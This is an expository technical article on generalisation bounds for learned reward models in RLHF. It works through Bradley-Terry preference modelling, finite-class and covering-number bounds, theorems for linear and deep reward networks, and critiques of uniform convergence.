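# Generalisation bounds for learned reward models when prompts change between training and deployment

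## Reward models and the finite-class bound

A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm then adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model's scores replace human judgments at this stage, which involves far more responses than anyone could read.

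Most of the responses that a reward model scores in deployment were never labelled, and many of the prompts are new too. A generalisation bound is an upper limit, valid with a stated probability, on a trained model's error on new examples, in terms of its error on the training examples. The simplest such bound in statistical learning theory applies to a model chosen from a finite list. It assumes that the list was fixed before anyone saw the data, that the examples are independent, and that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Reward models fit these assumptions poorly. A network's weights can take so many values that the list is too long for the bound to be useful, the same raters and prompts recur throughout a preference dataset, and users ask about topics that the labelled prompts don't cover.

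### How comparisons become scores

Given a prompt $x$, a language model that already follows instructions produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person marks the better one. The prompt, responses and label form one preference pair for training. The reward network often starts as a copy of that language model, with an extra linear layer on top that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

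Training also needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the average log-loss

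$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the labeller preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the other one. A pair in which the preferred response leads by 1 costs 0.31; if it trails by 1, the pair costs 1.31. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead, so the logistic curve is used partly for convenience.

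The data are also much sparser than in sport. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score. The network therefore has to generalise even when scoring labelled responses, inferring each score from features that the response shares with others.

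The Bradley-Terry model can also be false. Suppose people prefer A to B with log-odds of 1, and B to C with log-odds of 1. Any reward function then implies log-odds of 2 for A over C, because reward differences add up. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This condition generally fails when labellers' attention varies between comparisons, but developers still fit the model.

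### What comparisons leave open

Take any function $c$ of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any preference probability or the log-loss on any dataset. For example, scores of 2 and 1 for two responses fit the labels exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

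*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, in a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed set of items, the data determine the scores up to one additive constant, provided that comparisons link all the items. When labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, as they usually do, no chain of comparisons links one prompt to another, so the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

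This does little harm in the later stages of RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, at least in the standard set-up that penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point. It has two consequences for the theory. First, the learned reward's values cannot be guaranteed to be close to the true ones, so a guarantee has to concern rankings or reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Second, a count of candidate reward functions should treat functions with the same differences as one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) does this explicitly by assuming a class in which no two members agree on all differences.

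### Ranking error, measured and true

The ranking error of a reward model $r$ is the probability that it orders a preference pair against the label, with ties counted as errors. This probability depends on where the pairs come from. Let $P$ be the training distribution, which draws a prompt, draws two responses to it and collects a label. Let $Q$ be the deployment distribution, which differs only in drawing its prompts from what users send. Let $\mathrm{err}_P(r)$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q(r)$ be the true ranking errors under the two distributions, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r)$ be the measured error, the fraction of the $n$ training pairs that $r$ gets wrong. Developers can compute the measured error, but they want to know $\mathrm{err}_Q(r)$.

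A good model need not bring any of these numbers near zero. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, labellers under the Bradley-Terry model choose the worse one 27 per cent of the time, so even the true reward function has a ranking error of 27 per cent on such pairs. Disagreement between people also keeps the error above zero. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51 per cent of the audience prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A reward function that does not know who is asking will contradict at least 49 per cent of them. How developers build the pairs matters too. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if every rejected response is plainly bad, the model may learn only coarse distinctions from the data. A low ranking error on such pairs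 is then no evidence that the model has learned subtle ones.

Training minimises log-loss rather than ranking error. Each misranked pair has a log-loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the measured ranking error is at most the average log-loss divided by $\ln 2$. Ranking error is easier to use in a proof because each pair contributes 0 or 1, whereas log-loss is unbounded. Barreto and colleagues prove their bound for log-loss, so they first cap the logarithm and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

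### One model that nobody chose

Fix one reward model $r$ before looking at the data. For each training pair let $X_i$ be 1 if $r$ misranks it and 0 otherwise. The average of the $X_i$ is the measured error. Each $X_i$ has mean $\mathrm{err}_P(r)$, because each pair comes from $P$; this is where the distribution enters. If the pairs are independent, the $X_i$ are independent as well, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from their mean:

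$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r) - \mathrm{err}_P(r)\big| \ge \varepsilon\Big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the acceptable probability of failure, and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get a gap of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive this result the same way in their lecture notes. For 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is 0.014. It is much larger for smaller samples. For the one-sided version of the inequality, which has 1 in place of 2 inside the logarithm, *Some Statistical Learning Theory* lists gaps of 0.39 for 10 examples, 0.12 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000, and states that none of these figures applies to a classifier chosen using the same data.

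The warning is needed because training selects a model by its measured error. If a million reward models each order every pair by an independent coin toss, all of them have a true error of 0.5. On 10,000 pairs, each model's measured error has a standard deviation of 0.005, but the lowest measured error among the million will be roughly 0.476. An algorithm that minimises measured error returns the model with that score, and the gap of 0.024 between its true and measured error is well above the 0.014 bound that holds for a single model.

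A developer can avoid the problem by testing on pairs that played no part in training. The trained model does not depend on those pairs, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, however large the network. The held-out pairs must still be independent, and the test measures error only under the distribution that produced them.

### All the candidates at once

A guarantee from the training data themselves has to hold for whichever model training returns. The standard route is to make it hold for every model that training could return. Let $H$ be the hypothesis class, the set of those reward functions, and let $|H|$ be their number. For each member there is an unlucky event, that its measured and true errors differ by $\varepsilon$ or more, and Hoeffding's inequality gives each such event a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance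 of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. Hence

$$\Pr\Big[\text{some } r \in H \text{ has a gap of at least } \varepsilon\Big] \le 2|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ again gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training pairs, every $r$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{err}_P(r) - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

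This is a uniform convergence guarantee, meaning that measured and true error are close for all members of the class at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the topic a chapter in the standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*. Because the guarantee covers every member of the class, it applies to whichever one the training algorithm chooses, even though the algorithm minimises log-loss instead of ranking error.

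For a million candidates, 10,000 independent pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction $2|H|/\delta$ is 40 million, its natural logarithm is 17.5, and the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{17.5/20{,}000} \approx 0.03$. A reward model that misranks 25 per cent of its training pairs therefore has a true error between 22 and 28 per cent, unless the sample is among the 5 per cent for which the bound may fail. The coin-tossers' gap of 0.024 is within the bound.

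The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so having a billion candidates instead of a million would widen the gap only from 0.030 to 0.035. Narrowing the gap takes many more pairs, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. *Learning via Uniform Convergence* solves the same inequality for the sample size, $n \ge \ln(2|H|/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. By this formula, a gap of 0.01 for the million candidates takes about 88,000 pairs.

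The proof does not use the Bradley-Terry model or require the true reward function to belong to $H$. Labels may be noisy or cyclic, or come from people who disagree. Zhao also proves a much tighter bound, $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which would be 0.0017 here. That bound requires a candidate that agrees with every label and a trained model with no errors on the sample, and human preference labels are too noisy for that.

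*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) applies the same two steps to $M$ "anchors", a finite set of points that represent different preferences, and derives the same formula with $M$ in place of $|H|$.

### What each premise holds up

If deployment prompts come from a different distribution, the proof remains correct, but it bounds $\mathrm{err}_P$ rather than $\mathrm{err}_Q$, because the $X_i$ average out to $\mathrm{err}_P$. For example, a reward model might misrank 10 per cent of pairs on coding prompts and 60 per cent on medical ones. If 99 per cent of the training prompts are about coding and the rest are medical, its true error on the training distribution is 10.5 per cent. If half the deployment prompts are medical, its error there is 35 per cent. A larger training sample would only give a more precise estimate of the 10.5 per cent. The two errors are linked by the density ratio,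 the factor by which medical prompts have become more common, which here is 50. Zhao lists distribution shift among the things that classical bounds do not address.

Hoeffding's inequality may not hold when examples are dependent. The factor $n$ is in the exponent because errors in independent examples tend to cancel, and errors in dependent examples may not. In an extreme case, a dataset of 10,000 pairs consists of 1,000 independent pairs, each copied ten times. The formula still gives 0.03, but the valid figure, with $n = 1{,}000$, is 0.094. Real comparisons are dependent in subtler ways, through shared raters and prompts. Barreto and colleagues show that with a fixed number of raters, their bound levels off above zero however many pairs each rater labels.

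The class must be fixed in advance because the first step of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model that does not depend on the sample. Suppose a developer looks at the data first and then writes down a class with a single member, a lookup table that reproduces every training label and guesses at random on everything else. With $|H| = 1$, the formula bounds the gap at 0.014, but the table's measured error is 0 and its true error on new pairs is about 0.5.

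The second step, the union bound, uses the assumption that the class is finite. A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so the sum over its members has infinitely many equal terms and the upper limit on the probability of failure becomes infinite. One way to fix this is to use covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to come close to every member of the class.

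A cruder repair relies on the fact that computers store weights with finite precision. A reward model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ functions, so the class is finite and the theorem applies. With 10,000 pairs, the gap is about 1,970, so the model's ranking error is at most its measured error plus 1,970. This bound is correct but uninformative, since we know without any labels that an error rate cannot exceed 1.

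Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but no more informative than having no data. It is not evidence that the model is bad. For rankings, a bound on the error should be below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. Reducing the gap for the 7-billion-weight model to 1 would take about 39 billion preference pairs. Even if a developer freezes a network built without these pairs and trains only a final layer of 4,096 weights, the gap is still 1.5 with 10,000 pairs, and reducing it to 0.15 takes a million.

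A related complaint is that nobody can evaluate the bound. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that many published guarantees for reward learning contain the complexity of the reward class or the unknown optimal parameters. They argue that such a guarantee has no meaning in practice when the complexity of the class is unknown.

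Counting the whole class more cleverly can tighten the bound only up to a limit. Zhao recounts experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. A reward network with that ability could reach a measured error near 0 on preference labels chosen by coin toss, while its true error stayed at 0.5. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of pairs has to hold for those labels too, so its gap cannot be much below 0.5. A tighter bound has to use something else about the network, such as the size of its weights or how far training moved them.

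## Bounds that measure the size of an infinite class

Computers store weights with finite precision, so the finite-class bound formally applies to every reward network, but the number of functions is far too large for the bound to be useful. For the model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, raising the number of preference pairs from 10,000 to 100,000 only lowers the bound on the gap from about 1,970 to about 620.

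With the same 100,000 pairs, the gap is 0.48 for a linear head, which is a final layer of 4,096 weights on a frozen network. This is below 1 but still too large to be of much use. A head that misranks 25 per cent of its training pairs might misrank up to 73 per cent of new ones. To guarantee better-than-chance ranking, the head would have to misrank fewer than 2 per cent of its training pairs, and human labels are too noisy for that.

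Even the figure of 0.48 holds only if the developer fixes the features (the 4,096 numbers that the frozen network computes) without using the preference data. Pretraining on other text is allowed. But if the developer fine-tunes the whole network on the preference pairs and then counts only the last layer, the class depends on the sample, and the proof fails as it did for the lookup table. The developer can instead train the features on half the pairs and the head on the other half, which gives a valid gap of 0.67. Using the data to pick the best of ten frozen networks loosens the bound much less, because it raises the logarithm of the class size by only 2.3, from about 45,000.

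### Covering numbers

Two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight count as two functions, although they score every response almost identically. A covering number avoids this double counting. The distance between two reward functions is defined here as the largest difference between their scores on any prompt and response. An $\varepsilon$-cover is a finite list of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list, and the covering number $N_\varepsilon$ is the length of the shortest such list.

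The finite-class proof then needs one more step. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so that the log-loss on a pair varies by at most $R$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to the $N_\varepsilon$ functions in the cover. Training may return a function outside the cover, but some function in the cover has scores within $\varepsilon$ of it. Their reward differences are therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and so are their log-losses, because the log-loss never changes faster than the reward difference. This applies to the measured log-loss and to the true one, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class has a gap between the two of at most

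$$4\varepsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_\varepsilon/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The argument doesn't work directly for ranking error, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order. This is one reason theorists usually work with log-loss or preference probabilities.

If a linear head has $d$ weights, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most $B$, its covering number at resolution $\varepsilon$ is at most $(1+2B/\varepsilon)^d$, which has logarithm $d\ln(1+2B/\varepsilon)$. This is still proportional to the number of weights, but a factor that depends on the logarithm of the resolution replaces the 16 bits per weight. With 4,096 weights, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the logarithm is about 21,700, or about half the figure from counting bits. For 100,000 pairs, the bound on the gap in log-loss is 0.70. This is again vacuous, because a reward model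 that gives every response the same score has a log-loss of 0.69.

Rademacher complexity works better than counting for weights this small. It measures how well a class can fit random signs, and for a linear head it depends on the length of the weight vector, not on the number of weights. It gives a gap of about 0.02 in this example, although its main term grows in proportion to the length. The best-known theorems on reward learning nevertheless rely on counts of functions or parameters.

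### Brackets of preference probabilities

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of a class of reward functions by their preference probabilities rather than their rewards. Each reward function assigns a probability to each possible label on each pair. An $\varepsilon$-bracket consists of a lower and an upper function whose values, summed over the two labels, differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair. A reward function belongs to the bracket if its preference probabilities lie between these two functions for every pair and label. The bracketing number is the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-brackets needed to cover the whole class.

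Brackets suit maximum-likelihood training. The upper function gives every label at least as much probability as any function in the bracket does, so a limit on how well the upper function fits the data applies to every function in the bracket. Because brackets count probabilities, reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt share a bracket, whereas a cover of the rewards themselves may need separate entries for them.

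Zhan and colleagues note that the bracketing number is of the same order as the covering number because a comparison has only two outcomes. For linear rewards with features of length at most 1, they show that the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order $d\log(B/\varepsilon)$.

Their main theorem bounds how far a learned policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses, can fall short of a comparison policy that the data cover well. The algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over these functions. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the square root of the logarithm of the bracketing number at resolution $1/n$.

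### A general theorem step by step

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a similar result with explicit constants. They assume independent pairs, Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and $R$, and a true reward function $r^*$ that belongs to the class. Their algorithm also chooses a policy against an unfavourable reward model, one that fits the labels well while giving the policy a low reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's true expected reward falls short of that of a comparison policy by at most

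$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\ln(N_\varepsilon/\delta)}+4K}{4\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient, which limits how much larger an error can be on the comparison policy's responses than on the training pairs. $K$ measures how far the comparison policy has moved from the original language model. A corollary extends the result to new prompts.

The proof begins with a cover of the class at resolution $\varepsilon = 1/(6(1+e^R)n)$. It shows that, for every function in the cover at once, the measured log-loss on the labels exceeds that of $r^*$ by an amount that grows with the squared error in the function's preference probabilities, minus a slack of $2\ln(N_\varepsilon/\delta)/n$. The resolution has to be this fine so that moving from the cover to the whole class adds at most $1/n$ to the slack. The proof then converts errors in probabilities into errors in reward differences,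 and uses the coverage coefficient to bound those errors under the comparison policy.

Stopping before the last step gives a guarantee for the reward model itself. Let $\hat r$ be the function in the class with the lowest measured log-loss. It fits the labels at least as well as $r^*$ does, because $r^*$ was one of the candidates. Its squared error in probabilities therefore cannot exceed the order of the slack. On new pairs from the training distribution, the root-mean-square error of its reward differences is then at most

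$$c\,(1+e^R)^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_\varepsilon/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a numerical constant. The result assumes that training really finds the minimum of the log-loss, which gradient descent on a large network need not do.

### The price of realisability

The assumption that $r^*$ belongs to the class is called realisability. The finite-class bound only compared a model's measured error with its true error, so it did not need this assumption. Liu and colleagues' argument compares a model with the true reward function, which is a stronger kind of result and requires realisability.

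Realisability fails if people care whether an answer is factually correct but the frozen features carry no information about correctness. No linear head can then match the true reward, and more data only bring the trained head closer to the best linear approximation. Realisability also fails if preferences are cyclic. A low log-loss on held-out pairs is evidence that the class contains a useful function, but the theorem requires the class to contain the true reward exactly.

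### Why large rewards are expensive

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 when $R=1$ and about 22,000 when $R=5$. It comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is nearly flat far from zero. If one response has a reward 5 higher than the other, people choose the worse one 0.67 per cent of the time, and if the gap is 6, 0.25 per cent of the time. It takes many comparisons to tell these rates apart, so a small error in the estimated probability can correspond to a large error in the reward.

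However, much of the factor is an artefact of the proof. The slope of the logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first response. Liu and colleagues bound $p$ and $1-p$ separately by their smallest possible values, although the two cannot both be small. The exact minimum slope would give a factor of about 5 at $R=1$ and 150 at $R=5$. Zhan and colleagues' theorem uses the exact slope. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the factor, so, ignoring the covering number, going from $R=1$ to $R=5$ takes about 2.6 million times as many pairs under the looser factor and about 900 times under the exact one.

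Neither version gives a useful figure for a linear head with 4,096 weights and 100,000 pairs. Even with $C=1$ and $K=0$, the formula of Liu and colleagues bounds the shortfall at about 13 for $R=1$ and about 25,000 for $R=5$, although the shortfall can never exceed $R$. Using the exact slopes would reduce these bounds to about 5 and 170, both still above $R$.

### Linear rewards

Linear rewards allow a more direct proof. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. Their theorem limits the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. If $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, they measure the error by

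$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2}.$$

Each term in the sum is the squared error in one pair's reward difference, so this data-weighted norm is the root-mean-square error on the training pairs. When the pairs determine all the weights, it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

with high probability. The factor $1/\gamma$ again reflects the flatness of the logistic curve and grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The proof needs no cover, and Zhu and colleagues get slightly better logarithmic factors than earlier work because they avoid the union bound. With 4,096 weights and 100,000 pairs, the square root is about 0.2. Four times as many pairs would halve it.

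The norm does not measure errors in the weight on a feature that never differs within a pair. If the two responses in every pair either both cite sources or both omit them, the weight on citing sources has no effect on any $z_i$, so it can be completely wrong while the norm is zero. Zhu and colleagues add a small penalty term to handle such weights, but it can only keep them within limits set in advance.

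A small data-weighted error also does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the one with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, regardless of the number of comparisons $n$ in the dataset. On the same problem, a pessimistic version of the algorithm, which marks down responses poorly represented in the data, loses an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

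The theorem also doesn't cover the usual way of training reward models, which changes the features as well. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model trained with RLHF, used a reward model trained this way. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they hold the features fixed for simplicity.

### Deep networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, let the whole network learn and do not require the true reward to be a function that the network can represent exactly. They assume only that it is smooth. Their smoothness parameter $\beta$ roughly counts how many derivatives of the reward stay bounded. A larger network can approximate a smooth function more closely, but it can also fit more noise, and the theorem chooses a depth that balances the two errors. The resulting limit on the squared error, averaged over training prompts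 and summed over responses, has the leading term

$$d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}(\ln n)^2\, n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

up to factors that do not depend on $d$ or $n$. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

For an input of 768 numbers, a common size for a text embedding, and $\beta=2$, the exponent is $-1/386$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the term takes $2^{386}$ times as much data, a factor of about $10^{116}$. With the logarithm included, the term rises as data are added until the dataset reaches about $10^{335}$ pairs. The term needs this much data to shrink because the theorem has to cover every smooth function of 768 variables, including functions that vary independently in every part of the space. Real preferences presumably have much more structure than that, but the smoothness assumption doesn't capture it.

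The same formula requires a much smaller increase in data in low dimensions. With 10 inputs and $\beta=2$, halving the term that is a power of $n$ takes 128 times as much data. The main experiments of Luo and colleagues use 10 inputs, two possible responses and a reward function made of sines. They trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons. As network size increased, the chosen responses first got better and then got worse, as the theory predicts, though a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. These results support the trade-off between approximation and noise, but they do not test the rate at 768 dimensions.

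The theorem also assumes a finite set of responses that is the same for every prompt, with enough comparisons to link them all. The bound contains the square root of the number of responses, divided by a measure of how well the comparisons connect them. With $m$ responses, that measure is at most $2/(m-1)$ however the developer allocates the comparisons, so the bound grows at least as fast as $m^{3/2}$. This is manageable for ten actions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 pieces each. Most responses in a preference dataset also appear only once.

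### A bound that developers could compute

Chen and colleagues object that nobody can evaluate such bounds, and propose bounding the error in the network's parameters instead. They take the gradient of each pair's reward difference, which shows how the difference changes with a small change in each weight. They then build a matrix like the one behind the data-weighted norm, using these gradients in place of feature differences. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\alpha$, measures how much the reward differences on the training pairs change when the weights move in the direction that affects them least. If $\alpha$ is positive and the other conditions hold, the parameter error tends to zero as the number of pairs grows. They point out that the earlier extension of Zhu and colleagues to nonlinear rewards leaves an error that does not vanish even with infinite data.

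One version of Chen and colleagues' theorem evaluates the matrix at the unknown true parameters. Another uses the learned parameters, which a developer has, so they claim that the bound is computable. The developer would still need limits on the reward's first and second derivatives and on how fast the second derivatives change. For nonlinear rewards, the theorem also requires the parameters to lie in a sufficiently small region and the sample to exceed an unspecified size. The true parameters must also lie in the search region, so the theorem still assumes realisability. Chen and colleagues list the case without realisability as an open problem.

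The complaint about unknown complexity only partly applies to covering numbers. If a network has $d$ parameters in a ball of radius $B$, and the gradient of its reward has length at most $b$, then its covering number is at most $(1+2Bb/\varepsilon)^d$. Chen and colleagues make both assumptions, so they too restrict the complexity of the class. A developer who knows $B$ and $b$ could compute this bound, but for a large network it would be too large to be useful. The complaint applies better to coverage coefficients, whose definition involves the unknown true reward and a maximum over the class.

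The condition on $\alpha$ is the most serious obstacle. Each pair gives information about one direction in the space of weights, so 100,000 pairs cover at most 100,000 directions. In a network with 7 billion weights, at least 6.9999 billion directions remain, and $\alpha$ is 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is empty in that case. More pairs would not solve the problem for a transformer. Scaling up the value matrix of one attention head and scaling down its output matrix by the same factor leaves every reward unchanged. Comparisons therefore give no information about that direction, and $\alpha$ is 0 for every dataset. A linear head trained on more pairs than it has weights can meet the condition, but the theorem of Zhu and colleagues already covers that case.

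### What a rate is good for

Defenders of these theorems can reply that they are meant to show how error depends on the amount of data, the size of the class and the choice of comparisons, not to certify a particular model. Chen and colleagues likewise say they want a bound in order to learn how the error scales with sample size and which data to collect.

The defence is strongest for linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policies: no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage, so the rate is not just a result of how they proved it. A developer who trains a linear head and doubles the number of features can reasonably expect to need about twice as many pairs for the same worst-case guarantee.

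An upper bound alone is weaker evidence about scaling, because it may grow for reasons unrelated to the true error. A better estimate of one slope reduced the factor of 22,000 in Liu and colleagues' theorem to 150. The theorem of Luo and colleagues does not imply that real reward models get worse with more data.

The theorems can also help developers choose which comparisons to collect. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses whose feature differences are least well covered by the existing data. Chen and colleagues tried a related idea on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters and labels computed from the known true reward. After training on 100 comparisons, the model ordered 73 per cent of the pairs correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised this to 77 per cent, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96 per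 cent. The experiment shows that a quantity from a bound can help in collecting data even when the bound gives no useful guarantee. It does not show that the method would work for a language model, where that eigenvalue is zero.

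## Bounds for the model that training produced

A bound based on covers or brackets has to hold for every function in the class, including functions that training would never return. In some settings, even shrinking the class to the models that gradient descent does return does not help, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

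### When good models still have a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter first trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images, so ten times as many images cut it by more than 60 per cent. Two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, which is nearly fivefold for ten times the data. The weights had moved further from their starting values to fit the extra images. These runs updated the weights after every image, and the bounds scaled better with $n$ when batches were larger.

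They then proved that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that reveal the label and a huge number that contain random noise. Gradient descent learns the informative coordinates, but it also adds a copy of each training example's noise to the weights. Suppose the informative coordinates add 4 to the score of the correct label, and a training example's own stored noise adds another 32. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the stored noise shifts the score of a new example by only about 1 in either direction, so the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong.

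Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. On this reversed dataset, the noise stored in the classifier counts against the correct label, so the score is about $4-32=-28$ and the classifier gets every example wrong. Likewise, for almost any dataset a developer might draw, a classifier trained on the reversed version has a true error near 0 but a measured error of 1 on the drawn dataset. Uniform convergence therefore gives a gap of at least $1-\varepsilon$, even if all classifiers in the class have a true error of at most $\varepsilon$.

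This result concerns classifiers, not reward models, though a linear reward head could run into the same problem, since it classifies preference pairs by their feature differences. The example is also artificial, and it does not show that uniform convergence fails for the networks people use. The classifier that spoils the bound does worse on the sample than on new data, which is harmless. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually limit only how much worse a classifier does on new data than on the sample, are nearly vacuous in their examples too. They add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

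One answer, used in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019), is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained model. In the linear example, the stand-in could be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has almost the same error on the training set and on new data, and noise no longer affects its predictions. For a real network, it is hard to find a stand-in that is both simple and accurate.

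### Paying for a model in bits

The finite-class proof gives each candidate an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$. Unequal shares work too, provided that the developer fixes them before seeing the data and they add up to at most $\delta$. If candidate $r$ gets the share $\mu(r)\,\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\mu(r))+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The weights $\mu$ form a prior, and the bound is tighter for a model with a larger weight. A developer can choose the prior by fixing a code for describing models and giving a model with a $C$-bit description the weight $2^{-C}$. Each bit then adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the numerator. If the developer starts from a public pretrained network, the code only has to describe the change that training made, which may take far fewer bits than describing all the parameters.

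A PAC-Bayes bound extends this to a distribution $\rho$ over trained models. In the version that McAllester proved in 1999, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{err}_P(r) \le \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\rho}\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)$ is the average of $\ln(\rho(r)/\mu(r))$ over models $r$ drawn from $\rho$. It measures how much the trained distribution $\rho$ differs from the prior $\mu$, in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If the prior is uniform over a finite class $H$ and training picks a single model, the divergence is $\ln|H|$, as in the finite-class bound.

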